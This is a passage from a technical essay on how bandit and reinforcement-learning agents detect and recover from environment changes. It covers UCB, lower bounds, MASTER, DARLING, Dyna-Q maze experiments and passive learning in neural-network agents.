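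UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is one of the best algorithms for fixed payoffs. It adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and picks the option with the highest sum. In a common version the bonus is $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is how often the learner has tried that option. While an option goes untried, its bonus slowly grows until the learner tries it again. If payoffs never change, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of $t$, and no reasonable algorithm can beat that rate.

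### Rare tries and old averages

The same thrift makes UCB slow to notice an improvement. If an option is worse than the favourite by 0.5, UCB has tried it about $8\ln t$ times by round $t$. That makes 111 tries in the first million rounds, and the next one comes about 133,000 rounds later. The wait is always proportional to $t$, because the logarithm goes up by a fixed amount whenever $t$ grows by a fixed factor. (The softmax agent's recovery time was also proportional to the length of its earlier training, though for a different reason.)

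Exploring more often isn't enough, because the learner also has to outweigh its old data. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) show this for ε-greedy in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*. One option always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second half. The changing option's average stays below 0.5 until the learner has collected as many ones from it as zeros. Random tries come at the same rate before and after the change, so catching up takes about as long as the first half. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/8$, whatever the value of ε.

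Old averages can delay a learner's response even when the option it is using gets worse. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated 10,000 rounds with three options that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third probability rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB responded to the rise very quickly, because its estimate for the third option was still quite uncertain. After the fall it took a very long time to return to the first option, although it kept receiving the lower payoffs. If it took the third option in all 2,000 good rounds, that option's average would need roughly 8,000 further tries to fall to 0.5 (ignoring the exploration bonuses), and only 5,000 rounds were left.

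### The square-root lower bound

Garivier and Moulines also proved a limit that applies to every learner, including randomised ones. Suppose that in an environment without changes, a learner tries some inferior option $N$ times in $T$ rounds. If the run is divided into somewhat more than $N$ equal blocks, the learner tries the option less than once per block on average, so in some blocks it learns almost nothing about the option. If the option becomes the best one during such a block and then reverts, the learner will probably miss the change, and its loss will be proportional to the block's length, about $T/N$.

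Each of the $N$ tries also cost something in the unchanged world, so $N$ is at most proportional to the regret there. Apart from some extreme cases that are easy to handle separately, this gives

$$R_{\text{fixed}} \times R_{\text{changed}} \ge C\,T$$

where $C$ depends on the payoffs but not on $T$. UCB keeps the first factor near $\log T$, so the second is at least of order $T/\log T$, which is almost as bad as never noticing the change. A learner that wants to do well in both worlds has to accept a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in at least one of them. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14.

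### How often to probe

A small calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a learner has a favourite option and takes an alternative with probability $a$ in each round, as a probe. Each probe costs $c$, so probing costs $aTc$ over the run. At some point the alternative becomes better than the favourite by $g$. The next probe comes $1/a$ rounds later on average and the learner loses $g$ per round until then, so the delay costs about $g/a$. The total,

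$$aTc + \frac{g}{a},$$

is smallest at $a = \sqrt{g/(Tc)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{gcT}$.

For example, an agent has a million rounds, and its usual route returns 1.0 when a former dead end starts to return 1.1. In this case, $c=1$ and $g=0.1$.

| Probing rate $a$ | Cost of probing | Cost of delay | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 | 10,010 |
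| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 0.00032 | 316 | 316 | 632 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

The best rate is about 0.0003, or one probe every 3,160 rounds. If the shortcut opened halfway through the run, a plain softmax agent with a step size of 0.1 would lose about 50,000, because it would not recover before the run ended. So the loss from an exploration stall is mostly avoidable in this example, though the learner loses the 316 from probing whether or not the shortcut ever opens.

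The calculation assumes one probe is enough to recognise the improvement. If payoffs are noisy and the learner needs ten probes, the best total rises from 632 to about 2,000. With $A$ options to watch and $N$ changes, the same reasoning gives a total of $2\sqrt{(A-1)NgcT}$. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, proved a lower bound that grows similarly, as $\sqrt{ANT}$.

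However, Huang and colleagues' bound measures the regret from having to work out, after every change, which of several nearly equal options is best. Even a learner that knew the exact times of the changes would incur this regret. Garivier and Moulines keep the differences between payoffs fixed, so a learner that knew the change times in their setting would have only logarithmic regret. Their $\sqrt{T}$ therefore comes from having to detect the changes. Huang and colleagues suspect that reacting to unknown change times is the main bottleneck, and that bounds which leave it out may be too low.

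The best probing rate depends on the length of the run and the number of changes, which a learner usually doesn't know. The method in *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) doesn't need to know the number of changes, because it probes less often the longer it goes without an alarm. The $j$-th set of probes comes at a time roughly proportional to $j^2$ after the last alarm, so the number of probes grows as $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the time since that alarm. This is much faster than UCB's $\log t$, but probes still take up a shrinking share of the steps.

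### Forgetting and detection

A learner that probes must also act on what it finds, and ε-greedy shows how old averages can hinder this. Garivier and Moulines analysed one remedy, *sliding-window UCB*, which uses data from only the most recent rounds. When the number of breakpoints is known and the payoff differences are fixed, a well-chosen window keeps the regret within a logarithmic factor of $\sqrt{T}$.

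Mendelson and Tadmor showed that this guarantee weakens if the payoff differences can shrink as $T$ grows. The worst-case regret is then at least of order $T^{2/3}$, even with a single breakpoint and the best possible window, because a short window makes the learner keep relearning which option is best and a long one keeps outdated data. EXP3.S, a softmax-style algorithm that keeps every option's probability above a floor, still has regret close to order $\sqrt{T}$. This difference may not matter much in practice, since with two options the proven lower bound for sliding windows exceeds the proven upper bound for EXP3.S only when $T$ is more than a trillion.

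The other remedy is to keep all the data until a change is detected, then restart. Huang and colleagues combine an ordinary bandit algorithm with a statistical change detector and a schedule of forced exploration, in which the learner takes every option once at regular intervals. The bandit algorithm doesn't use the results of these forced tries. When the detector finds a shift in any option's payoff, the learner discards all its data, including data on the other options. If the changes are far enough apart, the regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

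Huang and colleagues argue that finding out whether the best option has changed is about as hard as learning from scratch, unless the learner has prior knowledge about what is likely to change. Without that knowledge, restarting everything because of one changed option may be less wasteful than it seems.

### When payoffs can only fall

The lower bound of Garivier and Moulines depends on an inferior option improving while the learner isn't choosing it. This can't happen if payoffs can only fall. The learner's preferred option can then stop being the best only by getting worse, and the learner observes this because it keeps choosing that option. Its old estimates of the other options may be too high, but it corrects such errors by trying those options and observing their payoffs. The learner therefore doesn't need forced exploration, but it does need to give recent payoffs enough weight.

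In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of UCB with an adaptive window achieves near-optimal regret when payoffs can only fall. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how payoffs fall or whether the learner's own choices cause the decline. They contrast this with earlier proofs that no algorithm can do similarly well once payoffs may also rise. The difference between a closed path and an opened shortcut therefore affects what any algorithm can guarantee, not just how softmax policies behave.

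Huang and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound of order $\sqrt{ANT}$ for falling payoffs as well. When the payoff of a learner's preferred option collapses, the learner still has to choose among the remaining options, which can take many tries if their payoffs are nearly equal.

In the corridor maze, some payoffs fall and others rise. When the old corridor closes, a learner that compares up-to-date estimates will soon try other routes. But if it settles on the side door, its estimate for the new corridor will still be 0, as it was before the change, and it can correct that estimate only by deliberately trying that corridor.

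### MASTER

In sequential problems, a learner has to reach a state before it can test an action there. For several years the leading general method was MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER works with many learning algorithms. It runs copies of the algorithm over periods of different lengths, starts new copies at random times, and restarts everything if the rewards differ too much from the copies' predictions. Its published guarantee matched the best possible dependence on $T$ and required no prior knowledge of the changes.

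Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated the constants in MASTER's tests and guarantee. MASTER has two tests for changes. In a run of a million steps, one test requires a discrepancy of more than 15 between rewards and predictions, and the other more than 5. But rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, so neither discrepancy can exceed 1. According to their theorem, the detection scheme needs a run of at least 1.24 billion steps to work, or 143 billion for a bandit with two options. In shorter runs, MASTER restarts at random. For any run of up to $4\times10^{14}$ steps, the guaranteed limit on regret is also higher than the largest regret possible. For a million steps, the limit is about 1.4 billion, and the largest possible regret is a million.

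Two years later, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), by the same researchers, reported a more basic problem, an error in the proof of MASTER's guarantee. At the start of each block of time, MASTER makes random draws that determine when fresh copies will run. The proof calculates the probability that a copy starts at a given moment, on the condition that the block is still running. But a fresh copy can trigger the restart that ends the block, so whether the block is still running depends on the earlier draws, and the condition changes the probability. The guarantee therefore currently lacks a valid proof, and the researchers doubt that there is an easy fix.

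They also estimated when MASTER can detect anything in sequential problems with a finite number of states. It needs at least $1.442\times10^{19}$ episodes, which would take more than 450,000 years at a million episodes per second.

### DARLING

DARLING stands for Detection Augmented Reinforcement Learning. Gerogiannis and colleagues began by proving a lower bound for sequential problems. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $N$ changes over $T$ episodes, any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

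$$\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$$

The proof uses tasks in which a tree of choices leads to a good or a bad end state. Almost every choice at the tips of the tree gives even odds of the two, and one gives slightly better odds of the good state. In some periods a second choice is better still, and the proof places it at the combination of state, action and step that the learner is expected to visit least.

The DARLING algorithm, like the bandit method of Huang and colleagues, separates learning from detection. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm in most episodes, but at regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts uniformly at random. The data from these probing episodes go only to the change detector, which keeps a separate record of rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step. When the detector raises an alarm, DARLING restarts the learner and clears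 the records. Under certain conditions, its regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the number or timing of the changes as input.

The guarantee requires changes to be far enough apart for the detector to collect the samples it needs. It also requires *reachability*, which means that random behaviour must reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. Some such condition is unavoidable, because a learner can't detect a change in a state it never visits. But it makes the guarantee weak for long routes. If a state lies 20 correct choices from the start and there are four actions at each step, a random agent reaches it about once in a trillion episodes, so the changes would have to be more than a trillion episodes apart for the guarantee to apply.

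In experiments with 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every competing method on all ten benchmarks, even though almost all of the experiments violated its conditions. It's less clear how much of that lead comes from detecting changes. For a maze with 25 squares, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, DARLING's formula initially schedules one probing episode in about 1,170. Without an alarm, that makes 43 in the whole run, with fewer than 900 observations to cover 2,000 combinations of state, action and step. The most difficult experiments averaged 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes. In a maze this small, most of those changes would pass without a single probing episode, so much of the lead would probably come from the underlying learning algorithm. DARLING probes more often in larger tasks.

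### The computation needed to replan

After an agent detects a change, it still has to work out what to do. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) proved that this can take a lot of computation even when the learner knows exactly what has changed. After a change to one action in one state, updating the estimate of the best achievable return can take time nearly proportional to $S \times A \times H$. This would mean that a tiny change can require about as much computation as starting over.

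However, the proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), results that relied on the hypothesis aren't necessarily false, but the bound on replanning no longer has a proof. Papadimitriou and Peng also showed, without using the hypothesis, that if the only change is a new action in some state, an approximate update takes time that grows only polynomially with the horizon and the required precision. An opened shortcut is often a change of this kind, so noticing it is harder than replanning.

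### Worst cases and typical tasks

Lower bounds describe the hardest problem in a class, and their proofs place the improvement wherever a particular learner is least likely to look. Real shortcuts open regardless of the agent's habits, and some will open right beside its usual route, where the agent finds them by accident.

Many agents also have information that the bandit model leaves out. A bandit learner knows nothing about an option's new payoff until it takes that option, but an agent at a junction may be able to see that a door is open. If it has learned to respond to open doors, it doesn't have to wait for a probe to discover the change.

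In another respect, the bandit results are too optimistic, because they assume that a probe reveals what an option is worth. If the agent hasn't yet learned the turns in the new corridor, even repeated probes can correctly show that the corridor is worse than the side door. To discover that the corridor can return 0.9, the agent has to keep practising a route that looks worse until it learns the turns.

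## Experiments in small mazes

Two maze experiments from 1990 showed that an agent learning a table of action values can recover much faster than a settled softmax policy when a path closes, but may never find a shortcut that opens. The experiments also tested a simple way to find shortcuts by making an action more attractive the longer the agent has gone without trying it.

### Tables of action values

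A *Q-learning* agent stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state. For a maze with 54 squares and four directions, this takes a table of at most 216 numbers. When the agent moves from square $s$ to square $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it updates the entry for the action it took:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, perhaps with some ε-greedy randomness. This choice depends only on the ranking of the estimates, so a small change in them can completely change the agent's behaviour.

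To see how this helps after a closure, treat each route as a single choice and move its estimate a tenth of the way towards every new return. Suppose the old route has an estimate of 1.0 and a known alternative has 0.5. If the old route closes and returns 0, its estimate falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and drops below 0.5 after seven failures. Ten times as much training beforehand would make no difference, because the estimate levels off at 1.0. The logits of a softmax policy keep moving apart during training, which is why that agent's recovery time grows with its training time. (The fixed step size matters here. The ε-greedy learner that Mendelson and Tadmor analysed averaged all its data equally, and it recovered slowly.)

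In the corridor maze, a value learner that chooses among four directions and picks at random 10% of the time would probably still find the side door first. With 50 choices at the barrier, it has about a 70% chance of going through the door by accident in one episode, against 2.5% for entering the new corridor. But it would switch to the corridor after about 160 episodes, whereas the softmax agent needs about 8,400 to reach even odds. The value learner would enter the corridor by chance about once in 40 episodes, and four successes would raise its estimate for the corridor from 0 to 0.31, just above the door's 0.3. As before, this assumes that the agent gets through the new corridor every time. If it succeeds only one time in five, the value learner will keep using the door too.

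### Dyna-Q

Q-learning uses each experience once, and each update passes value back by only one square. *Dyna* agents get more out of their experience by also learning a model of the maze and practising on it. Dyna-Q works as follows:

1. In the current square, take the action with the highest estimate (or, in many versions, a random action with probability ε).
2. Observe the reward and the next square, and apply the Q-learning update.
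3. Record the outcome in the model, overwriting any earlier record for the same action in the same square.
4. Repeat $k$ times: pick a random square visited before and a random action tried there, look up the outcome in the model, and apply the same update as if it had just happened.
5. Go back to step 1.

The fourth step, planning, uses computation but no real experience. In a larger maze from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to find the best policy and Dyna needed 62,000, though Dyna made about six times as many updates.

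### The blocking maze and the shortcut maze

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton compared three Dyna agents in mazes that changed partway through. The agents were plain Dyna-Q; Dyna-Q+, which adds an exploration bonus; and Dyna-AHC, which learns a separate policy with the help of a critic. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, then went straight back to the start. All three took ten simulated steps for each real one.

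In the blocking maze, a short route was open for the first 1,000 steps. Then it closed, a longer route opened elsewhere, and the run continued for another 2,000 steps. In the shortcut maze, only a long route was open for the first 3,000 steps. Then a shorter one opened, and the long one stayed open. Sutton plotted total reward over time, so the slope of each curve shows how often the agent reached the goal.

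| Agent | After the short route closed | After the shortcut opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyna-AHC | Curve almost flat | Slope unchanged |
| Dyna-Q | New route after about 800 steps | Slope unchanged |
| Dyna-Q+ | New route after about 800 steps | Steeper slope: found the shortcut |

The blocking results are averages over 50 runs.

After Dyna-Q first bumps into the barrier, its model correctly predicts that this move will leave the agent where it is, but its value estimates take longer to correct. A bump delays the agent by only one step, so with a discount factor of 0.95, each update moves the estimate toward 95% of its current value. With a step size of 0.1, the update lowers the estimate by just 0.5%, so halving it would take about 140 updates.

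However, the agent changes its behaviour sooner than that. All the estimates on its side of the barrier depend on the opening that has closed, and they fall at different rates. The agent heads for whichever square currently looks best, so it wanders around the closed-off part of the maze until it comes across the new opening. A single trip through adds the new opening to the model, and planning then raises the estimates along the route.

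Planning does little to help Dyna-AHC change its settled policy. Unlike Dyna-Q, which picks simulated actions at random, Dyna-AHC draws them from its current policy, so even the training data it generates in simulation mostly repeats what it already does. Its flat curve is what one would expect from the softmax calculations, although Sutton didn't test whether a saturated policy was the cause.

Plain Dyna-Q fails in the shortcut maze for a different reason. If the agent bumped into the wall early on, at the place where the shortcut later opens, its model records that bump. The record was correct at the time, and after the change the agent can correct it only by trying the same move again. Meanwhile, the long route still yields the expected reward, so nothing prompts the agent to try. During the remaining 3,000 steps, Dyna-Q takes 30,000 simulated steps in a model of the maze that has no shortcut,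 and more planning only makes the agent follow the long route more consistently.

### Why random actions don't find the shortcut

The simplest form of Dyna-Q always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it may have no chance of finding the shortcut. Mahmood's (2020) university lecture *Planning, Learning and Acting* uses an ε-greedy version, which gives the agent a very small chance.

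With a 10% random rate and four directions, each specific deviation from the usual route has a probability of 2.5%. In the corridor maze, one deviation at the junction is enough. But suppose the opening is four steps from the usual route. After the first deviation, the highest estimate usually points back towards the route, so the agent has to deviate again at every step. The probability of a run of four specific deviations is

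$$0.025^4 \approx 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 4 in 10 million. Even if the agent made 200 trips after the change and could start such a run from ten different squares on each trip, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching the opening this way.

A higher random rate doesn't help much. At 40%, a run of four still has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the agent departs from its preferred direction in 30% of its steps. Each extra step of distance multiplies the expected wait by 40 at the lower rate and by 10 at the higher one.

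### The Dyna-Q+ bonus

Dyna-Q+ makes deviations deliberate. For every action in every square, the agent keeps track of $\tau$, the number of steps since it last tried that action in the real maze. During planning, it replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. With $\kappa = 0.001$, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. The agent also plans with actions it has never tried, and initially assumes that they earn nothing and leave it where it is.

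Planning passes the bonus back from square to square, just as it does the reward for reaching the goal. If an action four squares away has gone untried for long enough, the estimates along the way rise until the agent walks there to test it, so it no longer needs four chance moves in the right direction to get there.

A remembered wall is especially attractive to this agent. The model predicts that a bump will leave the agent in the same square, so in simulation it can collect the bonus $b$ again and again. With enough planning, the estimate approaches

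$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

or $20b$ for a discount factor of 0.95. With $\kappa=0.001$, this reaches 1.0 after 2,500 steps without a real try. That is as much as the goal itself can be worth, so the agent would go and bump into the wall, which resets $\tau$ to zero.

Dyna-Q+'s wait between tries depends on $\kappa$ but not on how long the agent has been training, so it keeps testing old walls at a roughly steady rate, while UCB waits longer and longer. In the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+ learned the long route fastest of the three agents, then earned slightly less than it could have for the rest of the first 3,000 steps because it kept leaving the route to test other actions. According to Mahmood, it led early because the bonus sent it to less-visited parts of the maze, while plain Dyna-Q started out behaving almost at random because its initial estimates were all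 similar.

Sutton expected that Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q if the maze never changed. He suggested using a higher-level learning process to adjust the bonus to how often changes occur. The underlying problem is how to choose a probing rate without knowing how many changes to expect.

The bonus seems to matter much less when a path closes. In the blocking maze, plain Dyna-Q found the new route about as quickly as Dyna-Q+.

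### Rehearsing a route that no longer exists

Dyna-Q overwrites the old outcome in its model whenever a new one occurs. This works if the same action always has the same result, but if results vary by chance, the model has to keep some kind of average. *Reinforcement Learning—HW 8 Solution* (2020), a set of answers for a university course, suggests counting how often each outcome has occurred, and warns that old counts can skew the estimates after a change.

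The effect can be large. Suppose that an agent has gone through a doorway 1,000 times before it closes. After $n$ bumps, the model predicts that the agent will get through with probability $P = 1000/(1000+n)$. A failed try costs only one step, so if planning keeps the value table consistent with the model, the value of trying the doorway, as a fraction of what it was before, is

$$\frac{P}{1-\gamma(1-P)}$$

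With a discount factor of 0.95, this gives:

| Bumps so far | Predicted chance of getting through | Value compared with before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 0.83 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 0.69 |

A known detour that is seven steps longer is worth about 70% as much as the doorway was before it closed, so the agent prefers the closed doorway until it has bumped into it about 8,600 times. Each real bump lowers the doorway's estimated value a little, but planning raises it again by simulating trips through the doorway as if it were still open. The remedy in the course answers is to let old counts decay. If each new outcome gets a weight of 10%, the agent switches to the detour after 22 bumps.

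An old model can also contain several outdated routes to the same reward. In *Lightweight Adaptation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Torrey (2011) used *prioritized sweeping*, a variant of Dyna that makes the largest updates first, to train agents to deliver packages between rooms. Torrey then cut the reward for each delivery from 10 to 5. The best behaviour stayed the same, so the agents only had to lower their estimates. Yet their performance collapsed, and they took longer to recover than new agents took to learn the task.

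Torrey explains that when a delivery brought less reward than predicted, the estimates fell along the path the agent had just taken, which made other paths to the same delivery look better. The agent then had to try those paths and get the lower reward there too. A barrier that closes several openings at once could have the same effect, because the model keeps a route through each opening until the agent tries it. Deleting everything except the best old path solved the problem in this case. But when the destination of the last package moved, agents with this fix fell behind those that started from scratch.

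A model can even have the old policy built into it. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested agents in a grid with two goals, worth 4 and 2. After training, the value of the better goal dropped from 4 to 1, and the agents practised only in a small zone around it that they couldn't leave without ending the episode. They were then tested on whether they would head for the other goal from everywhere else in the grid.

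Three model-based agents had learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed. It used a one-step model, like Dyna-Q's, and updated randomly chosen squares. The second agent updated only the square it was in, so its estimates elsewhere stayed out of date. The third used a model that predicted the outcome two steps ahead. That outcome depended on how the agent acted at the second step, so the model's predictions outside the practice zone still reflected the old policy. The two agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward. They did worse than Sarsa, a learner without a model, which kept going to the devalued goal and collected a reward of 1. The agents had already learned about both goals and didn't need to explore, so these failures come from planning alone.

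A partly wrong model can still be better than none. In *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (2024), the goal in a T-shaped maze switched sides every 600 episodes, and the planning agents had a fixed, flawed model. An agent that planned from squares chosen uniformly at random wasted updates on false transitions but still collected more reward than Q-learning, which uses no model. An agent that learned to avoid planning from the squares where the model was wrong collected even more.

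### A maze that changes every day

Sutton's mazes changed once, whereas *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to walk from home to food every day in a grid where some of the barriers move each night. The agent sees only the four adjacent squares and estimates its position by counting its own steps. In the main experiment, barriers filled 30% of a 15-by-15 grid, about 10% of the barriers moved each night, and 2% of the agent's moves went wrong, which threw off its count. Each strategy ran for 20 days in 50 different grids.

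They compared strategies that use increasing amounts of memory:

- *Greedy* has no memory, but can smell which directions lead closer to the food.
- *LeastVisited* goes to the adjacent square it has visited least that day, and forgets everything overnight.
- *Path* repeats the last action it took in each square the day before.
- *ProbMap* remembers barriers and food for up to five days, estimates how reliable memories of each age are, and plans a route on the resulting map.

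Greedy, Path and ProbMap can all fail, for example at a new barrier, so each of them took turns with LeastVisited. The average number of steps to the food was:

| Strategy | With daily change and movement errors | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path + LeastVisited | 209 | 39 |
| Greedy + LeastVisited | 99 | 70 |
| ProbMap + LeastVisited | 80 | 18 |

LeastVisited alone took 250 steps under the harder conditions, and purely random moves took 1,965. An agent with perfect information would have needed 15.5.

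Path is the closest of these to a settled policy. It beats Greedy when nothing changes, but under the harder conditions it is only a little better than LeastVisited, which starts from zero every morning. The harder conditions add both change and movement errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from change alone. Path also has trouble in a world that never changes. In grids without barriers, it settled on a route that worked and never looked for a better one, so its routes averaged 28 steps, although the shortest had 14.

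ProbMap copes better because it can plan again when a route fails. It also discards memories after five days and treats any square it has no memory of as empty. A barrier that the agent hasn't seen for a while therefore disappears from the map, and the next plan may go straight through it. Somewhat like the Dyna-Q+ bonus, this gives the agent a way to discover openings away from its usual route. But the map needs constant updating, and performance suffered when Madani and colleagues froze it after day 10.

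ProbMap also performed worse when it forgot too quickly. When the food alternated between two corners, it took 178 steps on average with one day of memory and 28 with two days. With only yesterday's memory, it went to the wrong corner every day. Large position errors also made ProbMap perform worse, and at high enough error rates Greedy did better.

Madani and colleagues also tried DQN, the deep Q-learning method that Mnih and colleagues had used for Atari games. DQN replaces the value table with a neural network. In an empty grid without change or movement errors, it averaged 80 steps to reach the food over the first 20 days, about 30 after 50 days, and 20 after 200. When barriers filled just 10% of the grid, learning became unstable, and in some grids the agent still needed tens of thousands of steps after several days. Moving a tenth of the barriers each night made such failures more common.

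In the main experiment, which had three times as many barriers, random moves took at most about 30,000 steps to reach the food on each of the 1,000 days. So on days when DQN took over 50,000 steps, its learned preferences were probably keeping it away from the food. But this is weak evidence of an exploration stall after a change, since the trouble began in grids that never changed. Madani and colleagues attribute the trouble to unstable learning and the slow spread of reward information through the network. They tried only a few settings, and often couldn't complete even 20 grids with barriers.

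### From a few dozen squares to larger problems

In a small maze, researchers can calculate the best route, choose when it opens, and inspect every entry in the agent's table, so they can tell whether an agent never tried the shortcut or tried it and failed to learn. The shortcut maze is therefore strong evidence that a competent agent can stall even though it plans constantly and has more than enough time to learn the new route.

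The recovery times are much harder to generalise. After a closure, an agent that wanders around part of a 54-square maze will soon find any opening there. In a large building, the same wandering might take it nowhere near the new route. The position of the shortcut matters just as much, because an ε-greedy agent would quickly find a shortcut one step from its usual path.

The Dyna-Q+ bonus also takes up more of the agent's time as mazes grow. If a maze has 200 combinations of square and action, and the agent spends one extra step testing each of them every 2,500 steps, testing takes up 8% of its time. With 20,000 combinations, the agent would need eight times as many steps as it has, so it must either wait much longer between tests or leave most actions untested.

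Sutton acknowledged that his agents could explore the whole maze and always knew which square they were in. A robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, so if it kept a separate timer for every action in every state, nearly every action would count as untried. The robot has to generalise from similar situations instead, usually with a neural network. This could help it recognise an open door without testing it, but the network can also apply an outdated lesson in places where it was never true.

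## Experiments with neural-network agents

A neural-network agent can fail to recover from a change for reasons other than a lack of good data. In one experiment, only 1 of 18 agents recovered when they kept their store of old experience, but all 18 recovered when the experimenter emptied it. Missing data probably matters most when a better route opens while the old one still works, but few experiments with neural networks have tested that case cleanly.

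### Four possible causes

A neural network computes all its estimates from the same parameters, so an update for one state can also change the estimates for others. This creates new ways to fail after the environment changes, and the resulting behavior looks much like an exploration stall.

| Possible cause | What goes wrong | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing data | The agent hardly ever tries the better behaviour | Add examples of the better behaviour, recorded after the change |
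| Outdated experience | The replay buffer still contains outcomes from before the change | Delete those outcomes but keep the network |
| Forgetting | Training on recent data overwrites knowledge that is still correct | Test the agent on parts of the task that didn't change |
| Loss of plasticity | The network becomes worse at learning anything new | Train a fresh network on the same data |

(Definitions vary. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) counts any drop in performance after a switch of tasks as forgetting. By that definition, an agent that runs into a newly closed door has forgotten something, so the table uses a narrower one.)

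Most of these tests change more than one thing. Adding good examples to the buffer also dilutes the outdated ones, so a fair comparison would add an equal number of ordinary examples from the agent's own recent experience. Resetting the network is harder to interpret because a fresh network acts almost at random. The reset therefore provides new data as well as restoring plasticity, and either could explain a recovery.

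To tell whether the agent stalled because of lost plasticity or inadequate data, an experimenter could record its data and train two networks on the recording, one newly initialized and one copied from the agent, without letting either act. If only the new network learned the new task, the copied one had probably lost plasticity. If neither learned it, the recording probably lacked the necessary examples. Both networks would be at a disadvantage, though, because networks learn surprisingly badly from data that another agent collected.

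### Learning from another agent's data

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measured this disadvantage by training pairs of agents in tandem. The design follows a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same things but only one controlled their movements, and only that one developed adequate vision. Each pair had an active and a passive agent with the same network design but different random starting parameters. Both used Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. The active agent played an Atari game, and both networks trained on the same batches of its data in the same order. The researchers had the passive agent play only to measure its score.

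The passive agent generally did much worse in tests on 57 Atari games and several smaller tasks. After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than three-quarters of states, on average.

The likely reason is that the data contain few examples of actions the active agent doesn't prefer. If an agent chooses among four actions and picks at random 1% of the time, 1,000 visits to a state produce only two or three examples of each action it doesn't prefer. The passive network's estimates for these actions are mostly guesses. If one guess is too high, the passive agent takes that action whenever it plays and never learns from the result. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some actions, and the errors grew with training.

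Several variations support this explanation. The passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's when the active agent acted more randomly. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous action, made no substantial difference, as expected if the problem is a lack of unfamiliar actions. The researchers also trained the passive network towards the active network's targets, so that both learned from the same samples and targets, but the gap shrank only slightly.

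In the *forked* version, the researchers trained one agent normally for part of the run, then split it into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning and only supplied data, while the other trained on that data. The learning copy started out playing nearly as well as possible, and its data came from exactly the policy it started with, but its performance still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

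The network could still fit its training data, so the collapse doesn't look like a loss of plasticity. Its errors were on actions that were rare in the data. The network also collapsed when the researchers trained it on actual returns instead of its own estimates of the values of later states, so errors in those estimates can't be the main cause.

The problem seems to be generalisation from narrow data. On small control tasks, the gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. The passive agent did as well as the active agent when it shared all the active agent's layers except the last and trained only its own last layer.

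### How much of its own data an agent needs

In a final variation, both agents played and filled their own buffers, and the "passive" one trained on a mixture of both buffers. The passive agent closed much of the gap when 10% to 20% of its training data was its own, and all of it when half was.

The data an agent collects with a settled policy are narrow, and a network trained on them can be badly wrong about everything they leave out. But the agent can learn from its own data which actions it overrates, though not which ones it underrates. Another agent's data don't provide this correction, because that agent makes different mistakes.

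This complicates the first test in the table. If an experimenter replaces a stalled agent's data with recordings of successful trips through the new corridor and the agent still fails, missing data could be the cause, because the recordings contain few examples of the agent's own mistakes. Mixing the recordings with the agent's own experience would be a better test.

The tandem experiments show that data can be too narrow even to maintain a skill the network already has. They don't measure recovery from a change, because the games didn't change during training.

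### Who collects the first data after a change

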